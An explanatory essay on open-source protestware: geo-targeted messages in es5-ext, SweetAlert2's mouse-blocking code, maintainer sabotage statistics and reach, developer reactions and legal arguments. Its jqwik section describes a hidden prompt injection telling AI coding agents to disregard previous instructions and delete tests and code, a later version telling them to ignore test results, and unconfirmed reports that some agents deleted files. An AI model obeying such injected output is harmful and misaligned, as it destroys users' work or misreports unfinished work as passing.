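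ReversingLabs gives es5-ext's weekly downloads as 7.3 million in one place and about 10 million in another. Neither figure measures how many people in Russia read the message.

ReversingLabs concluded that users had not been adequately informed. A developer called Rush complained on GitHub that the package did more than it advertised and that the script slowed installation. Others found that antivirus programs flagged their products as infected because they contained es5-ext. The protest therefore caused minor problems for people far from Russia. npm 12 stopped running dependencies' setup scripts by default, so a new installation should skip the message unless the developer allows the script to run.

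The Gaza example was smaller and more open. In late October 2023 an npm user published e2eakarev and described it as a "free Palestine protest package". Its setup script checked whether the computer was in Israel and, if so, printed an English message that called for peace, asked for donations to humanitarian aid and supported the movement to boycott Israel. The message was signed "The Anonymous Protester". ReversingLabs found that the package did nothing else and had eight downloads in total. The author did not add the protest to a popular package, where version ranges could have delivered it automatically to people who had installed something else.

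### The 28 packages that blocked the mouse

A later protest affected website visitors rather than programmers. Cybersecurity News' *Threat Actors Weaponized 28+ New npm Packages to Infect Users* describes code in at least 28 npm packages, with nearly 2,000 versions between them. Socket, the security company that also analysed the 2026 attack on node-ipc, found the code.

The code checked whether the visitor's browser was set to Russian and whether the site's address ended in .ru, .by, .su or .рф, which are mostly Russian and Belarusian endings. On the first visit that met both conditions, it stored the time in the browser. If the visitor came back more than three days later, the code disabled the mouse on the whole page and played the Ukrainian national anthem in a loop. Because of the delay, a website owner in Moscow who tested a new version for an afternoon would have found nothing wrong.

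Socket traced the code to SweetAlert2, a library for pop-up boxes with more than 700,000 downloads a week, and found that other developers had copied it into their packages without knowing it was there. The headline is misleading about who was responsible, because the 28 packages contained copies of one protest and their maintainers did not sabotage anything. Visitors to an affected site would have had the same trouble whether or not the maintainer had included the code deliberately. Many of the packages ran to more than 100,000 lines, so their maintainers could easily miss a few lines about Russian web addresses.

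### How jqwik 1.10.0 addressed AI agents

A programmer using jqwik writes a rule that they expect to hold for every input, and jqwik tests it on 1,000 generated inputs by default. For example, the rule that two pieces of text joined together are longer than either piece alone fails if one piece is empty. Johannes Link, who maintains jqwik, released version 1.10.0 on 25 May 2026 through Maven Central, the main registry for Java.

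Whenever the new version's test engine started, it printed a one-line instruction to disregard previous instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. It then twice printed a control sequence that makes a terminal (the text window where programmers run commands) erase the current line and move the cursor back to its start, so a person watching the tests run would see at most a flicker.

The erasing worked only in a terminal, which acts on the control characters in a program's output. A program that saves the output usually records those characters along with everything else, so the sentence before them stays in the record. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) lists several places where the sentence remained readable, including the logs of automated testing services, the test panels in code editors, and AI coding agents that capture a command's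 output.

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools for reading and changing files and running commands. When a user asks one to fix a failing test, the model chooses a command, the agent's software runs it, and the output is added to the text the model reads before choosing the next command. The user's request and jqwik's output therefore both reach the model as text. The agent's developers can label the output and train the model to treat it as information, but the model still has to distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest of the text. Security researchers call text that exploits this weakness a prompt injection.

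A testing library is a particularly good place for a message aimed at AI coding agents. An agent needs test results to find out whether its code changes worked, so it is very likely to read what jqwik prints.

The library could not delete anything by itself. That would have taken an agent that followed the line and had permission to remove files.

### What Link disclosed, and when

Ramon Batllet, a Java developer, reported the line on 27 May. According to Snyk's timeline, he noticed something odd in his test logs after Dependabot, a GitHub service that proposes dependency updates, had brought in the new version. He converted the compiled package back into readable code, found the code that printed the line, and opened an issue on jqwik's GitHub page. He also reported it to the developers of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

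Later in the same article, Snyk says that Claude Code flagged the line the first time it ran the tests. It isn't clear whether Batllet or the agent noticed it first.

Snyk says the original release notes did not mention the hidden behaviour, while Link called his protest "openly communicated resistance". Batllet's reply on GitHub, which a reader reproduced under OSnews' *Open source project contains hidden instruction for “AI” agents*, explains the apparent conflict. The notes listed a "Breaking Change" and strongly discouraged using jqwik with coding agents, but did not describe what the software would do. Anyone who read them on 25 May could learn Link's policy, but would have had to read the source code to learn about the deletion instruction or the erasing. The code was public and contained a method named printMessageForCodingAgents.

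So Link had openly communicated his opposition to agents, but not the means he was using against them.

In the GitHub discussion, Link asked whether he was talking to a person or a chatbot. The OSnews writer also thought that AI had written Batllet's long posts, but an OSnews reader disagreed and found the posts respectful and clear. After other people called the release childish and illegal, Link told his critics to go ahead and sue him.

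He then rewrote the release notes to describe the line and how jqwik hid it. When Ars Technica asked for comment, he said he was "getting threats from many sides" and would say nothing more until he had spoken to a lawyer, according to Slashdot's *Fed Up With Vibe Coders, Dev Sneaks Data-Nuking Prompt Injection*. The notes later advised people to stop using 1.10.0.

### Whether any agent obeyed

In the best-documented case, Batllet reported that Claude Code had identified the instruction and ignored it. Snyk adds that the agent traced the line to the jqwik package, and answers "mostly no" to the question of whether the injection worked. Batllet described deletion only as a possibility "if a less-robust agent had followed it".

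Two other accounts say agents did delete files. Playtech.ro's *Experimentul care a păcălit AI-ul*, a Romanian article citing The Register, reports that several agents followed the instruction and removed important files. The Executive Brief's *Jqwik’s May 25 stdout order wiped bot-made tests* says developers reported that their logs and tests were disappearing. Neither names an affected project or an agent that obeyed. The claims may come from complaints on jqwik's GitHub page, where angry people had a reason to exaggerate and anyone could open an issue as a joke.

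If the deletions happened, a victim should easily be able to publish better evidence. Coding agents commonly log their commands, and most programmers use version control, which shows when files disappeared. Without such evidence, the reports of deletion are much weaker than the report of the refusal.

But a single refusal is also weak evidence, because it shows only how one agent responded in one developer's project. Other agents had different permissions and used models with different training. A user whose agent deleted a few tests might have blamed the agent without looking for a cause in jqwik.

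### Link's reasons and his critics

Link had explained his view of AI six months earlier in *To Gen or Not to Gen*, a blog essay that grew out of a magazine article he wrote with a colleague. The essay was meant to help readers form an informed ethical opinion of generative AI. According to the technology news site TechSpot, Link accepted that the technology had benefits but thought its costs outweighed them. He pointed to high energy use, electronic waste, online misinformation and unresolved questions about the use of other people's intellectual property.

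That is a serious case for refusing to use AI and for asking users to keep it away from one's own project, but it doesn't explain why Link chose deletion. His only public answer to that seems to be his remark on GitHub that it was funny to hear supporters of generative AI complain about "deliberately destroying someone's work". He presumably meant that AI companies had already done this to the people whose work they trained on. Even if they had, the tests at risk belonged to jqwik's users, not those companies.

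Batllet made much the same objection. He told Link that he did not object to the "defensive intent", but that an agent has no interests, so the person using it would bear the loss. He also complained that the instruction had no opt-out and did not tell the agent to warn its user first. He decided to stop using jqwik because he could not depend on a maintainer who would ship something destructive and hide it from some readers.

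HD Moore, chief executive of the security company runZero, also objected to the hiding and called the release "mean". He added that it had probably deleted tests written by users as well. That remark is better read as a description of what the instruction said to do than as a report of damage.

OSnews sided with Link, arguing that people who let an AI tool add code they don't understand have only themselves to blame if it causes trouble, and that more developers should fight back. This is partly right, since an agent with unrestricted access to a person's files is dangerous whatever jqwik prints. But it is odd to blame users for missing a line that Link had erased from their screens. The argument also assumes that the careless person is the one who suffers, but on a shared project, one programmer's agent could delete tests that a colleague had written by hand.

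### The ban in version 1.10.1

Link soon released version 1.10.1 with a milder instruction. The jqwik user guide for that version has a section called "Anti-AI Usage Clause", which states that the project "is not meant to be used by any 'AI' coding agents at all". The section also quotes the full instruction, which forbids agents to use the library and tells them to disregard previous instructions and ignore all jqwik test results.

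The line now appears on people's screens too, unless they change a setting to hide it. In captured output it always appears.

An agent that obeyed this version would delete nothing, but it might ignore a fault that jqwik had found and tell its user that the work was finished. Users can now read about this risk in the guide and either keep agents away from jqwik or choose another library.

### Notice, nuisance or attack

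In *A Short History of Protestware*, written for Socket, Gooding (2024) proposes that a protest becomes malware when it interferes with the software's purpose or the user's experience, or when it acts without the user's consent. The releases in this table test both parts of that rule.

| Release | Disclosed beforehand? | Who could refuse it? | Effect if it worked as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| e2eakarev | Yes | Anyone who read its description | A message |
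| es5-ext | Not adequately | Developers who happened to know | A message |
| Packages with SweetAlert2's code | No | Not the website's visitors | A page that ignores the mouse |
| jqwik 1.10.0 | The policy, but not the instruction | Developers who read the source code | Deleted tests and code |
| jqwik 1.10.1 | Yes | Developers who read the guide | An agent that ignores test results |

Lack of consent is a good reason to complain about a protest message, but it isn't enough to make the message an attack. Hardly anyone who received es5-ext through another package had agreed to a script that checked their location, so Gooding's rule would classify it as malware. Yet she describes messages of this kind to Russian users as among the "more benign" protests, which seems right.

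Interference is a better guide, and it covers the blocked mouse. That code destroyed nothing, but it would still have been a problem for someone trying to book a doctor's appointment on a Belarusian website. This part of the rule is harder to apply to jqwik 1.10.0, which ran its tests as usual and left the terminal looking normal. The only danger was what another program might do after reading the output.

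Disclosure helps only if it reaches people in time and tells them what will happen. Link's policy statement did not describe what would happen. Even a full description would not have reached many people who received jqwik through another dependency, and it could not have protected a programmer from the deletion instruction if a colleague ran the agent.

The remaining test, damage, is the most important, provided it means the damage a release would do if it worked as written. Judged only by results, jqwik 1.10.0 would be an attack on a computer where an AI agent followed its line of text and harmless on any other, though Link had sent both the same thing. By the fairer standard, es5-ext was an undisclosed notice, SweetAlert2's code was a serious nuisance, and jqwik 1.10.0 was an attempted attack, though a crude one that no one has shown succeeded.

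Snyk resists that conclusion, calling the release protestware and "not a real attack", though the same article describes it as the first clear case of a maintainer using prompt injection as a supply-chain weapon. Snyk also doubts that the release belongs in the CVE catalogue of software flaws, because Link acted deliberately, but node-ipc's wiper was also deliberate and has a CVE number. A stronger reason for doubt is that jqwik's instruction could do nothing unless an agent followed it, so part of the flaw lies in software that Link did not write.

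## How common sabotage by maintainers is, and how far one maintainer can reach

Nobody has published a reliable rate of sabotage by maintainers. Researchers have collected thousands of malicious releases, but they usually sort them by technique, such as a misspelled package name, and rarely record whether the publisher was authorized. A maintainer's reach is easier to measure, because registries show who can release each package and which packages depend on it.

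### What the catalogues record

CNCF's catalogue comes closest to a direct count because it has a "Malicious Maintainer" class. Its current table has 96 entries, dated from 1975 to 2026, and eight of them (8.3 per cent) are in that class. Two of the eight are the account takeovers of ua-parser-js and of coa and rc. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) also lists both among attacks with stolen credentials. Excluding them leaves six entries (6.3 per cent): event-stream, colors.js with faker.js, node-ipc, XZ Utils, The Great Suspender and acroread.

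This figure depends on which incidents are counted. CNCF files polyfill.io under "Publishing Infrastructure", although a company acquired the domain and then controlled the script. Reclassifying it would bring the total to seven. Adding Essential Plugin and jqwik, which are missing from the table, would make nine cases out of 98, or 9.2 per cent. An older version of the catalogue had the same eight "Malicious Maintainer" entries out of 84. The share has fallen since then only because contributors added twelve incidents of other kinds.

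Filippo Valsorda, a professional open-source maintainer, got a higher share when he examined how attackers first gained access in 18 compromises. In *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises*, he attributes two of them (11 per cent), XZ Utils and polyfill.io, to someone handing over control. He thinks a third, lottie-player, may belong with them, which would bring the share to 17 per cent. Five other attacks began with phishing, in which a fake message tricks a maintainer into giving away login details. Valsorda left out packages that were malicious from the start, which raises the share of handovers. He also looked only for unauthorised access, so his list would not include an owner like Marak Squires, who needed no one's permission to sabotage colors.js.

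*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) counts malicious packages instead of incidents. The researchers identified 469 and obtained the code of 174, published between November 2015 and November 2019. In 61 per cent of these, the attacker had imitated the name of an existing package, hoping that someone would mistype it. The second most common method was to infect an existing package. In most of those cases the researchers couldn't determine how the attacker got in, so their data doesn't show what share of packages was sabotaged by someone entitled to publish them.

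Counting packages also gives extra weight to attackers who publish in bulk. Ohm and colleagues found that 157 of their 174 packages belonged to 21 clusters whose members shared code or dependencies, the largest with 36 packages. Adding the 17 unconnected packages gives about 38 campaigns. A lone sabotage release would therefore be 0.6 per cent of the packages but 2.6 per cent of the campaigns.

The newer datasets are larger but no more useful for identifying insiders. Niloy (2026), in *Autonomous OSS Threat Detection via Taxonomy-Aligned LLMs*, sorted 999 incidents from 2018 to 2026 into five classes, none of them for publishers who were entitled to publish. The classes are nearly equal in size, at 185 to 224 incidents each. Typosquatting, the use of misspelled names, makes up only 20 per cent, though it dominated the earlier collection. Nearly equal classes suit Niloy's purpose of testing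 a program that labels incidents, but they can't show how common each kind of attack is.

A better starting point would be packages that were harmless before they became harmful. Santos-Grueiro compiled a census of these from GitHub's malware advisories for npm between April 2023 and September 2026. A package qualified if at least three versions without a malware warning had appeared 30 days or more before the first malicious one. Its 1,654 packages come from only 33 incidents, because a single campaign can infect hundreds of packages. The census does not record how many of the publishers were entitled to publish. If one of the 33 incidents were sabotage of a single package by its maintainer, it would be 3 per cent of the incidents and 0.06 per cent of the packages.

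Sabotage by maintainers also becomes a smaller share of all malware when attackers publish more malicious packages of their own, even if maintainers sabotage as many releases as before. Most malware on PyPI arrives as new packages, according to PyPI's *Incident Report*. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) counts 38 reports of deliberately embedded malicious code in 2018 and 2,168 in 2024.

### Why the share is uncertain

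These counts leave out sabotage that nobody has noticed. In Ohm and colleagues' collection, malicious packages were available for an average of 209 days before anyone publicly reported them, and half were available for more than 67 days. The longest-lived, rpc-websocket, went unreported for 1,216 days after an attacker took over the abandoned package. A list compiled at the end of 2025 would have missed Essential Plugin, because the buyer planted the backdoor in August but didn't use it until the following April.

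A maintainer could also disguise sabotage as a mistake. Ohm and colleagues point out that malicious code and carelessly insecure code can be technically identical and differ only in the programmer's intention. If a maintainer deliberately weakened a password check and later apologised for the bug, the incident would probably be recorded as an ordinary security flaw.

Publication records often don't show whether a release came from the maintainer or from someone who had stolen the maintainer's account. In March 2026 an attacker used the account of the lead maintainer of axios, a package that programs use to request data over the web, to publish two malicious versions. One of them, 0.30.4, followed the maintainers' genuine 0.30.3. Santos-Grueiro found that the records for 0.30.3 and 0.30.4 listed the same account, and that neither version had provenance, the signed record of where a release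 was built. The account's email address differed only because the attacker had changed it. Even provenance would not prove that the maintainer consented, since attackers in the census had published 119 malicious versions through projects' own automated release systems.

Legitimate releases can also look suspicious. In 2023, a maintainer of semver, a package that compares version numbers, manually published version 6.3.1 to bring a security fix to people on an older release line. Earlier releases on the newer line had provenance, but this one didn't, so the package manager pnpm rejects it as a "possible package takeover" when users turn on a rule against releases missing provenance that earlier ones had.

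Investigators make similar mistakes. Valsorda first attributed the attack that reached tj-actions, a widely used tool for automated workflows on GitHub, to a handover, but in April 2026 he corrected the cause to a weakness in a workflow. With only 18 cases, relabelling one changes the share by more than five percentage points. OSV's contradictory entry on the 2026 node-ipc theft is another such mistake.

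In these two selective lists, entitled publishers account for between one in sixteen and one in six cases. Their share of all malicious packages is probably much smaller, because attackers can create new packages in bulk. Neither figure measures how likely a particular maintainer is to commit sabotage. Estimating that would require counting the maintainers who could have done so and didn't, and npm alone had almost 200,000 maintainers in 2018.

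### How to measure a maintainer's reach

The standard definition of reach comes from Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*. A package's reach is the set of all packages that depend on it, whether directly or through other packages. A maintainer's reach combines the reach of every package that person can publish:

MR(*m*) = the union of PR(*p*) for every package *p* that maintainer *m* can publish

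Here MR stands for maintainer reach and PR for package reach. The union matters because a package that depends on two of the same maintainer's projects counts only once. This invented registry has six packages:

| Package | Who can publish it | Direct dependencies | Packages it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-splitter | Ana | None | build-tool, framework, shop-kit |
| colours | Ana | None | logger, shop-kit |
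| build-tool | Ben | text-splitter | framework, shop-kit |
| logger | Ben | colours | shop-kit |
| framework | Chloe | build-tool | shop-kit |
| shop-kit | Dan | framework, logger | None |

One of Ana's packages reaches three other packages and the other reaches two. Both reach shop-kit, which is counted once, so she reaches four in total. Ben reaches two packages, Chloe one and Dan none. Dan chose only Chloe's framework and Ben's logger and may never have seen Ana's name, but his users also depend on her.

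Now suppose Ana gives Eve permission to publish text-splitter. Eve then has a reach of three without having written any code, while Ana's reach stays at four. Adding a maintainer therefore lets more people sabotage the package, unless the registry requires one maintainer to approve another's releases.

### npm's most influential maintainers

Zimmermann and colleagues applied this definition to npm's records up to April 2018, which covered 676,539 packages and 199,327 maintainers. The number of people with a large reach had grown every year:

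| Start of year | Maintainers reaching more than 10 packages | Maintainers reaching more than 10,000 packages |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2,152 | 59 |
| 2016 | 4,041 | 163 |
| 2017 | 6,680 | 249 |
| 2018 | 10,534 | 391 |

The top 391 maintainers were about 0.2 per cent of all maintainers. Installing an average package meant trusting about 80 other packages and 40 maintainers.

The researchers also asked how much damage a group of maintainers could do. They started with the maintainer who had the largest reach, then repeatedly added whoever would reach the most packages not already covered. The first 20 people reached more than half of npm. This method doesn't always find the group with the largest reach, so a different 20 might have reached more.

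By these standards event-stream was a fairly modest target. It reached 5,466 packages in April 2018, a few months before Dominic Tarr handed it over, and 1,165 other packages reached at least as many.

These figures are more than eight years old, and they measured possible exposure rather than damage. The calculation counted an abandoned experiment the same as a popular framework. It also ignored version ranges, so it included packages whose settings would have blocked a new release. But it left out private applications and most uses of programming tools. When the researchers included packages whose developers used eslint-scope as a tool, its reach rose to more than 100,000 packages.

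Later studies have used different measures, so they don't update the 391 figure. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (Zahan and colleagues, 2021) counted only direct dependents. It found that the top 1 per cent of npm maintainers by this measure, 4,743 people, had an average of 180 packages and 4,010 direct dependents each.

*Pinning Is Futile* (2025) instead measures a package's impact by the fraction of all npm downloads that a compromise of that package would affect, using a snapshot of npm from September 2023. This is closer to what users care about, because a package that reaches one very popular framework may endanger more people than one that reaches a thousand unused projects.

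### Packages with a single maintainer

In other recent counts, many packages depend on one person. According to a 2025 post on the blog Open Source Security, quoted in *Open Source is one person*, about 7 million of the 11.8 million projects in data from Ecosyste.ms had a single maintainer, as did about half of the 13,000 most downloaded npm packages. *State of npm Supply Chain Trust* (2026), an audit by the vendor getcommit.dev, reports that 15 of npm's top 50 packages have a single maintainer. Together, those 15 had 2.54 billion downloads a week.

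The pattern on PyPI is similar. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) simulates how better or worse maintenance of one package would affect the packages that depend on it. The model covers 718,750 packages, according to *showing our work* (2026), a post by the organisers of a fund that the study assessed. Among the packages the model selected for support, 42.6 per cent had a single maintainer, compared with between 23.7 and 36.5 per cent in the sets chosen by three existing funding schemes.

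These numbers show the risk of a maintainer falling ill or losing interest better than they show the risk of sabotage. A second maintainer may notice a harmful release or help repair it, but on npm either one can publish alone or shut the other out, as Squires seems to have done with colors.js.

Looking at one package at a time can also understate what its maintainer could do. CNCF's entry on node-ipc lists four other packages by its maintainer, Brandon Nozaki Miller, including js-queue and node-cmd, with a combined 4 million downloads, about four times as many as node-ipc. Those packages were not part of the sabotage, but their users also depended on Miller.

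### Maintainers with expired email domains

Zahan and colleagues also looked for npm accounts that an outsider could take over by buying the expired domain of a maintainer's email address and resetting the password. A second login factor can prevent this.

Zahan and colleagues downloaded the details of 1.63 million npm packages on 7 June 2021 and extracted about 93,000 email domains. A bulk search at GoDaddy, a company that sells domains, listed 5,346 of them as available. But 33 of a random sample of 50 were not for sale, so the researchers checked the whole list by hand. That left 2,818 maintainer addresses on domains anyone could buy, and those maintainers controlled 8,494 packages. The researchers warned that the true number might be higher because the bulk search could have missed some expired domains.

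Most of the 8,494 packages were obscure, with an average of 2.43 direct dependents and 53,000 downloads in a year. But 33 of the 14,892 packages the study classed as popular had at least one maintainer with an expired domain. These 33 averaged 11.1 million downloads a year, and more than 12,000 other packages depended directly on them. Most of the danger therefore came from a few dozen packages.

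The study also found that about 59 per cent of npm packages had not changed in two years, and that 645 popular packages had only inactive maintainers. An attacker might try to steal one of those maintainers' accounts or offer to help with the package, as right9ctrl did with event-stream.

In the accompanying survey of 470 npm maintainers, more than half agreed that expired domains were a weak point. Fewer than a fifth agreed that having one person maintain many packages was a weak point, and over 40 per cent disagreed. But Zahan and colleagues had sent the survey to the 10 per cent of maintainers who owned the most packages, so on the second point respondents were judging whether they themselves were a risk.

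Zahan and colleagues reported the expired domains to npm, but it isn't clear how many vulnerable accounts remain. PyPI has required a second login factor for publishing since the beginning of 2024, so controlling an old email address should no longer be enough to publish there. On npm, the 2026 node-ipc theft probably happened through an expired domain, almost five years after the researchers' warning.

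### Why rare sabotage can still do great harm

The expected harm from sabotage depends on how likely each maintainer is to commit it and how much damage that person could do. If, as an illustration, each of npm's 199,327 maintainers in 2018 had a 1-in-10,000 chance of publishing a sabotage release in a given year, there would be about 20 such releases a year. Most would affect almost nobody, and many would never appear in a catalogue. Sabotage by any of the 391 maintainers with the greatest reach would happen about once every 26 years, but that release could do more harm than all the others combined.

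The chances of sabotage are probably not equal across projects. Attackers who seek a handover choose projects that have many users, as the buyers of WordPress plugins did. Popularity can also give an owner a motive. Squires, for example, complained that large companies relied on his unpaid work. If sabotage is more likely in projects with greater reach, multiplying the average chance by the average reach would underestimate the harm.

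A package's reach limits how many people a release can affect, but the actual number also depends on how quickly they install it. In 2026 attackers used a stolen publishing key to release malicious versions of litellm, a Python package with 15 to 20 million installations a week. These versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI stopped distributing them. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of litellm installations were fetching the newest version automatically. The colors.js package was at least as popular, but its sabotaged version 1.4.1 had fewer recorded downloads by the day after its release, perhaps because many projects had already pinned an older version.

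## What developers thought of the sabotage, and whether it can be justified

Squires had defenders. *Developer Reactions to Protestware in Open Source Software* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed study of the arguments, examines online posts about the colors.js sabotage and the Russian-language message in es5-ext. Most posts took no side, but opponents of the protests outnumbered supporters by about two to one. The study compares the two protests with two ordinary security emergencies of late 2021: the account takeover of ua-parser-js and a severe flaw in log4j, a Java library that records what a program does.

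### What 684 posts contained

The researchers started from the first complaint on each project's GitHub page and followed links to other GitHub discussions. They also searched Reddit and Hacker News, two sites where programmers discuss their work. They found 1,640 posts about the two protests and kept the 684 that related directly to the sabotage or the message. Of these, 578 concerned colors.js and 106 concerned es5-ext, so the combined results mostly reflect reactions to colors.js.

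Two researchers read 20 posts together and drew up categories. Three researchers then sorted another 30 to see how well they agreed. Their kappa scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.80 across the different sets of categories, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They divided up the remaining posts and met to settle 139 of them, so most posts had only one reader.

| What the post contained | Share of the 684 posts |
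|---|---|
| Opposition to the protest | 21% |
| Support for the protest | 11% |
| No clear stance | 68% |
| A moral argument | 19% |
| A view about the philosophy of open source | 15% |
| A legal argument | 8% |
| A comment on the protester's reputation as a maintainer | 21% |
| A personal attack on the protester | 13% |
| Insults, profanity or malice | 9% |
| Technical instructions | 35% |

One opponent argued that colors.js had 44 contributors and that "it is their code, not his". A supporter accepted that the release was disruptive but defended "playfulness, developer wellbeing and personal agency". Some posts were hard to classify because their sarcasm could be mistaken for praise. One user, for example, thanked Squires for the update because "my console has never looked better".

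Many of the people who took no stance were asking what had happened or explaining how to get back to version 1.4.0, so they were not necessarily indifferent. *Going Viral* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a two-page conference poster with early results from more than two thousand posts, separated opinions from technical discussion. For colors.js, opinions made up 50.3 per cent and technical discussion 44.6 per cent. For es5-ext, opinions made up 77.3 per cent. That difference makes sense, because colors.js had broken programs that people needed to repair, while es5-ext had printed a message and left little to fix.

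### How quickly people reacted

The full study counted how many developers and posts each incident drew in its first days.

| | colors.js | es5-ext | ua-parser-js | log4j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers on GitHub, first day | 9 | None recorded | 21 | 24 |
| Developers on GitHub, first 7 days | 136 | 37 | 50 | 55 |
| Developers on GitHub, first 14 days | 139 | 155 | 56 | 56 |
| Reddit posts, first 7 days | 129 | None recorded | 191 | 50 |
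| Hacker News posts, first 7 days | 12 | None recorded | 7 | 41 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that protests spread faster on GitHub and security flaws on social media. The figures only partly support this, since both security emergencies were ahead on GitHub on the first day, and colors.js drew more Reddit posts in a week than log4j did.

The researchers also used different starting points in the comparison. For the protests, they counted from the day the maintainer added the code, when nobody else knew about it, and for the other two cases, from the date of GitHub's security notice. The first GitHub complaint about es5-ext came a week after the maintainer added the message, whereas someone had complained about ua-parser-js the day before GitHub's notice. The slow start for es5-ext therefore partly reflects how long the message went unnoticed.

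Counting posts also gives extra weight to people who post often. The 155 developers who argued about es5-ext on GitHub wrote 720 posts in two weeks, or nearly five each, compared with fewer than two each for colors.js.

### Who stopped using colors.js

In the researchers' sample, 146 projects depended on colors.js. When the data was collected in spring 2023, 15 per cent of them had removed it and 77 per cent had made no change. The researchers interpret this as a sign that developers are less likely to abandon protestware than a package with a security flaw.

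Their own figures contradict this. Only 6 per cent of the projects using ua-parser-js removed it, or about one of the 18. The confusion seems to come from the poster, in which Fan and colleagues reported that 82 per cent had abandoned ua-parser-js. The full study shows that these projects had kept the package and upgraded to a repaired version.

Developers who kept colors.js did not necessarily support Squires. Many projects had nothing to change once the harmful versions were gone from npm, and some may have been inactive.

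### People who did not post

The 139 developers who discussed colors.js on GitHub in the first two weeks were a tiny part of its audience. The study doesn't include people who repaired their servers without joining the discussion, or customers whose apps stopped working and who had never heard of npm.

The study cannot show how Russians felt about being singled out, because its categories do not record where the writers lived. It also leaves out node-ipc, the most destructive case, because most of the project's history had disappeared from GitHub. The full study omits Twitter too, after the company changed the rules for access to its data. According to the poster, someone on Twitter asked Squires about the new code before anyone had complained on GitHub.

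Later research has not filled these gaps. *On the Characteristics and Impacts of Protestware Libraries* (Finken, Chen and Rahaman, 2025) collected 163 libraries that people had altered or created to protest. The study found that maintainers did not always disclose the change and might hold to their beliefs despite complaints. Use of the JavaScript packages generally grew afterwards, but this is poor evidence of approval because many people receive packages as dependencies of other packages.

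Nobody appears to have asked a broad sample of developers whether a maintainer may ever sabotage a release. For *A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers*, Ayala, Tung and Garcia surveyed 80 maintainers and interviewed 22 about handling security flaws. Mistrust of the software supply chain was among the maintainers' hardest problems, but the study did not focus on sabotage. A project page at openSUSE, a community that makes a version of Linux, describes a plan to interview experienced maintainers about the ethics of protestware, but no results seem to have followed.

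### The argument from the gift

Together, the defences of Squires and Miller form an argument with four premises: the code was a gift, the licence contained no promises, users chose to accept new versions automatically, and protest is legitimate speech. If all four are true, users who received a sabotage release have no grounds for complaint against the maintainer.

The first premise is true and supports a right to stop. Someone who has given away code for ten years does not owe anyone another year of work. Squires came closest to using that right when he published an empty version of faker, although even that was more than stopping. The loop he added to colors.js and the wiper in node-ipc were new code, sent to people who were expecting something else.

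*Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) compares donated software with donated food and blood. Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, writes that under common law, the rules judges have developed case by case, the charitable nature of a donation does not affect whether the donor is liable for harm it causes. Legislatures later gave donors some protection, but generally left them liable for negligence or gross negligence.

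The gift argument is strongest when the sabotage only displays a message. A user who dislikes a sentence printed by free software loses very little and can use something else. The argument is weaker when one person speaks for software that many people made, as the commenter who mentioned the 44 contributors pointed out.

### Licences and the law

Open-source licences usually provide software "as is", disclaim any warranty and limit the provider's liability. Choi describes such terms as notice that the provider makes no contractual promise of quality. Since the mid-1990s, American courts have mostly applied contract law to software, especially when the only loss is financial, and this leaves users with little or no remedy. If an accidental bug in colors.js had crashed a company's website, the company would probably have had no claim.

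A disclaimer of quality does not plainly permit deliberate damage. An "as is" label on a free sofa covers a broken spring, but nobody would think it covered a razor blade that the giver had hidden in the cushion. Miller's wiper was deliberate damage of this kind, and so was the loop in colors.js, though it did less harm. Displaying a message doesn't need to be excused by the disclaimer unless the message breaks something.

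Most legal writing in this area is about carelessness. Choi cites a review of the scholarship in which no article endorsed extending software liability to open-source developers. The European Union's 2024 directive on defective products exempts free software supplied outside a commercial activity. *Unlimited Indemnity for Unpaid Developers?* (Mitchell, 2023) discusses a programmer's proposal for dealing with volunteers' legal risks, based on a clause in the Apache License, a common open-source licence.

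Choi disagrees with the consensus and would hold contributors liable for professional or gross negligence. A court applying that standard would presumably find it easy to hold someone liable for causing harm on purpose. His opponents mostly want to protect volunteers who make mistakes, so they have no particular reason to protect Squires or Miller.

Criminal law may be more relevant. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits knowingly transmitting a program and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorisation, according to *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021), a set of course notes. A maintainer could argue that users authorised the program by installing it. The obvious reply is that they authorised only the installation. That reply is strong for the concealed wiper but weaker for colors.js, which destroyed nothing. A message that damages nothing should fall outside the offence.

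None of the published accounts of these releases mentions a prosecution or lawsuit against Squires, Miller or Link. This doesn't show that what they did was lawful, since a victim who sued would have to prove a loss, perhaps in another country, against a volunteer who probably has no insurance and little money.

### The argument from automatic updates

One commenter whom Fan and colleagues quote said that anyone who suffered serious disruption had "brought it on themselves with their bad dev practices", because nobody had forced them to install the newest version unchecked. Miller made a similar point when he told critics of node-ipc to stay on a version they had reviewed.

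This is a fair criticism of a company with paid engineers and an important website, because such a company should know what it is installing. But a user who accepts automatic bug fixes has agreed to receive only bug fixes, and a maintainer who labels sabotage as a bug fix abuses that agreement. Even if the user was careless, the maintainer is still to blame.

Many of the people affected, such as Unity's customers, had not made the choice. As an alternative, Sberbank advised Russians to stop updating software for a time and check the source code of anything they needed, but OODA Loop's *Open source protestware sabotaging open source code as a form of hacktivism* describes that level of vigilance as unrealistic for most users.

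Users who accept automatic updates give the maintainer some freedom to make small changes they'll never read about. That freedom might cover displaying a line of text during installation, but it doesn't cover adding an endless loop, and even less hidden code that erases data.

### Protest as speech

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains the standard definition of open-source software. OSI's *Open source ‘protestware’ harms Open Source*, a statement from March 2022, calls the display of anti-war messages "a non-violent, creative form of protest that can be effective". It condemns the node-ipc wiper as indiscriminate, because it would harm peacemakers as much as warmongers. (It also wrongly attributes the wiper to peacenotwar, the package that displayed Miller's message.)

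OSI suggests that maintainers put their messages in the notes attached to code changes, or post accurate news about the war on the pages where users report problems, so that Russian programmers can read them without running any code. The programmer Gerald Benischke was blunter in *On the Weaponization of Open Source* (Benischke, 2022), an essay republished by the IEEE Computer Society. He wrote that putting malware into open-source software "no matter how well intentioned, is still injecting malware".

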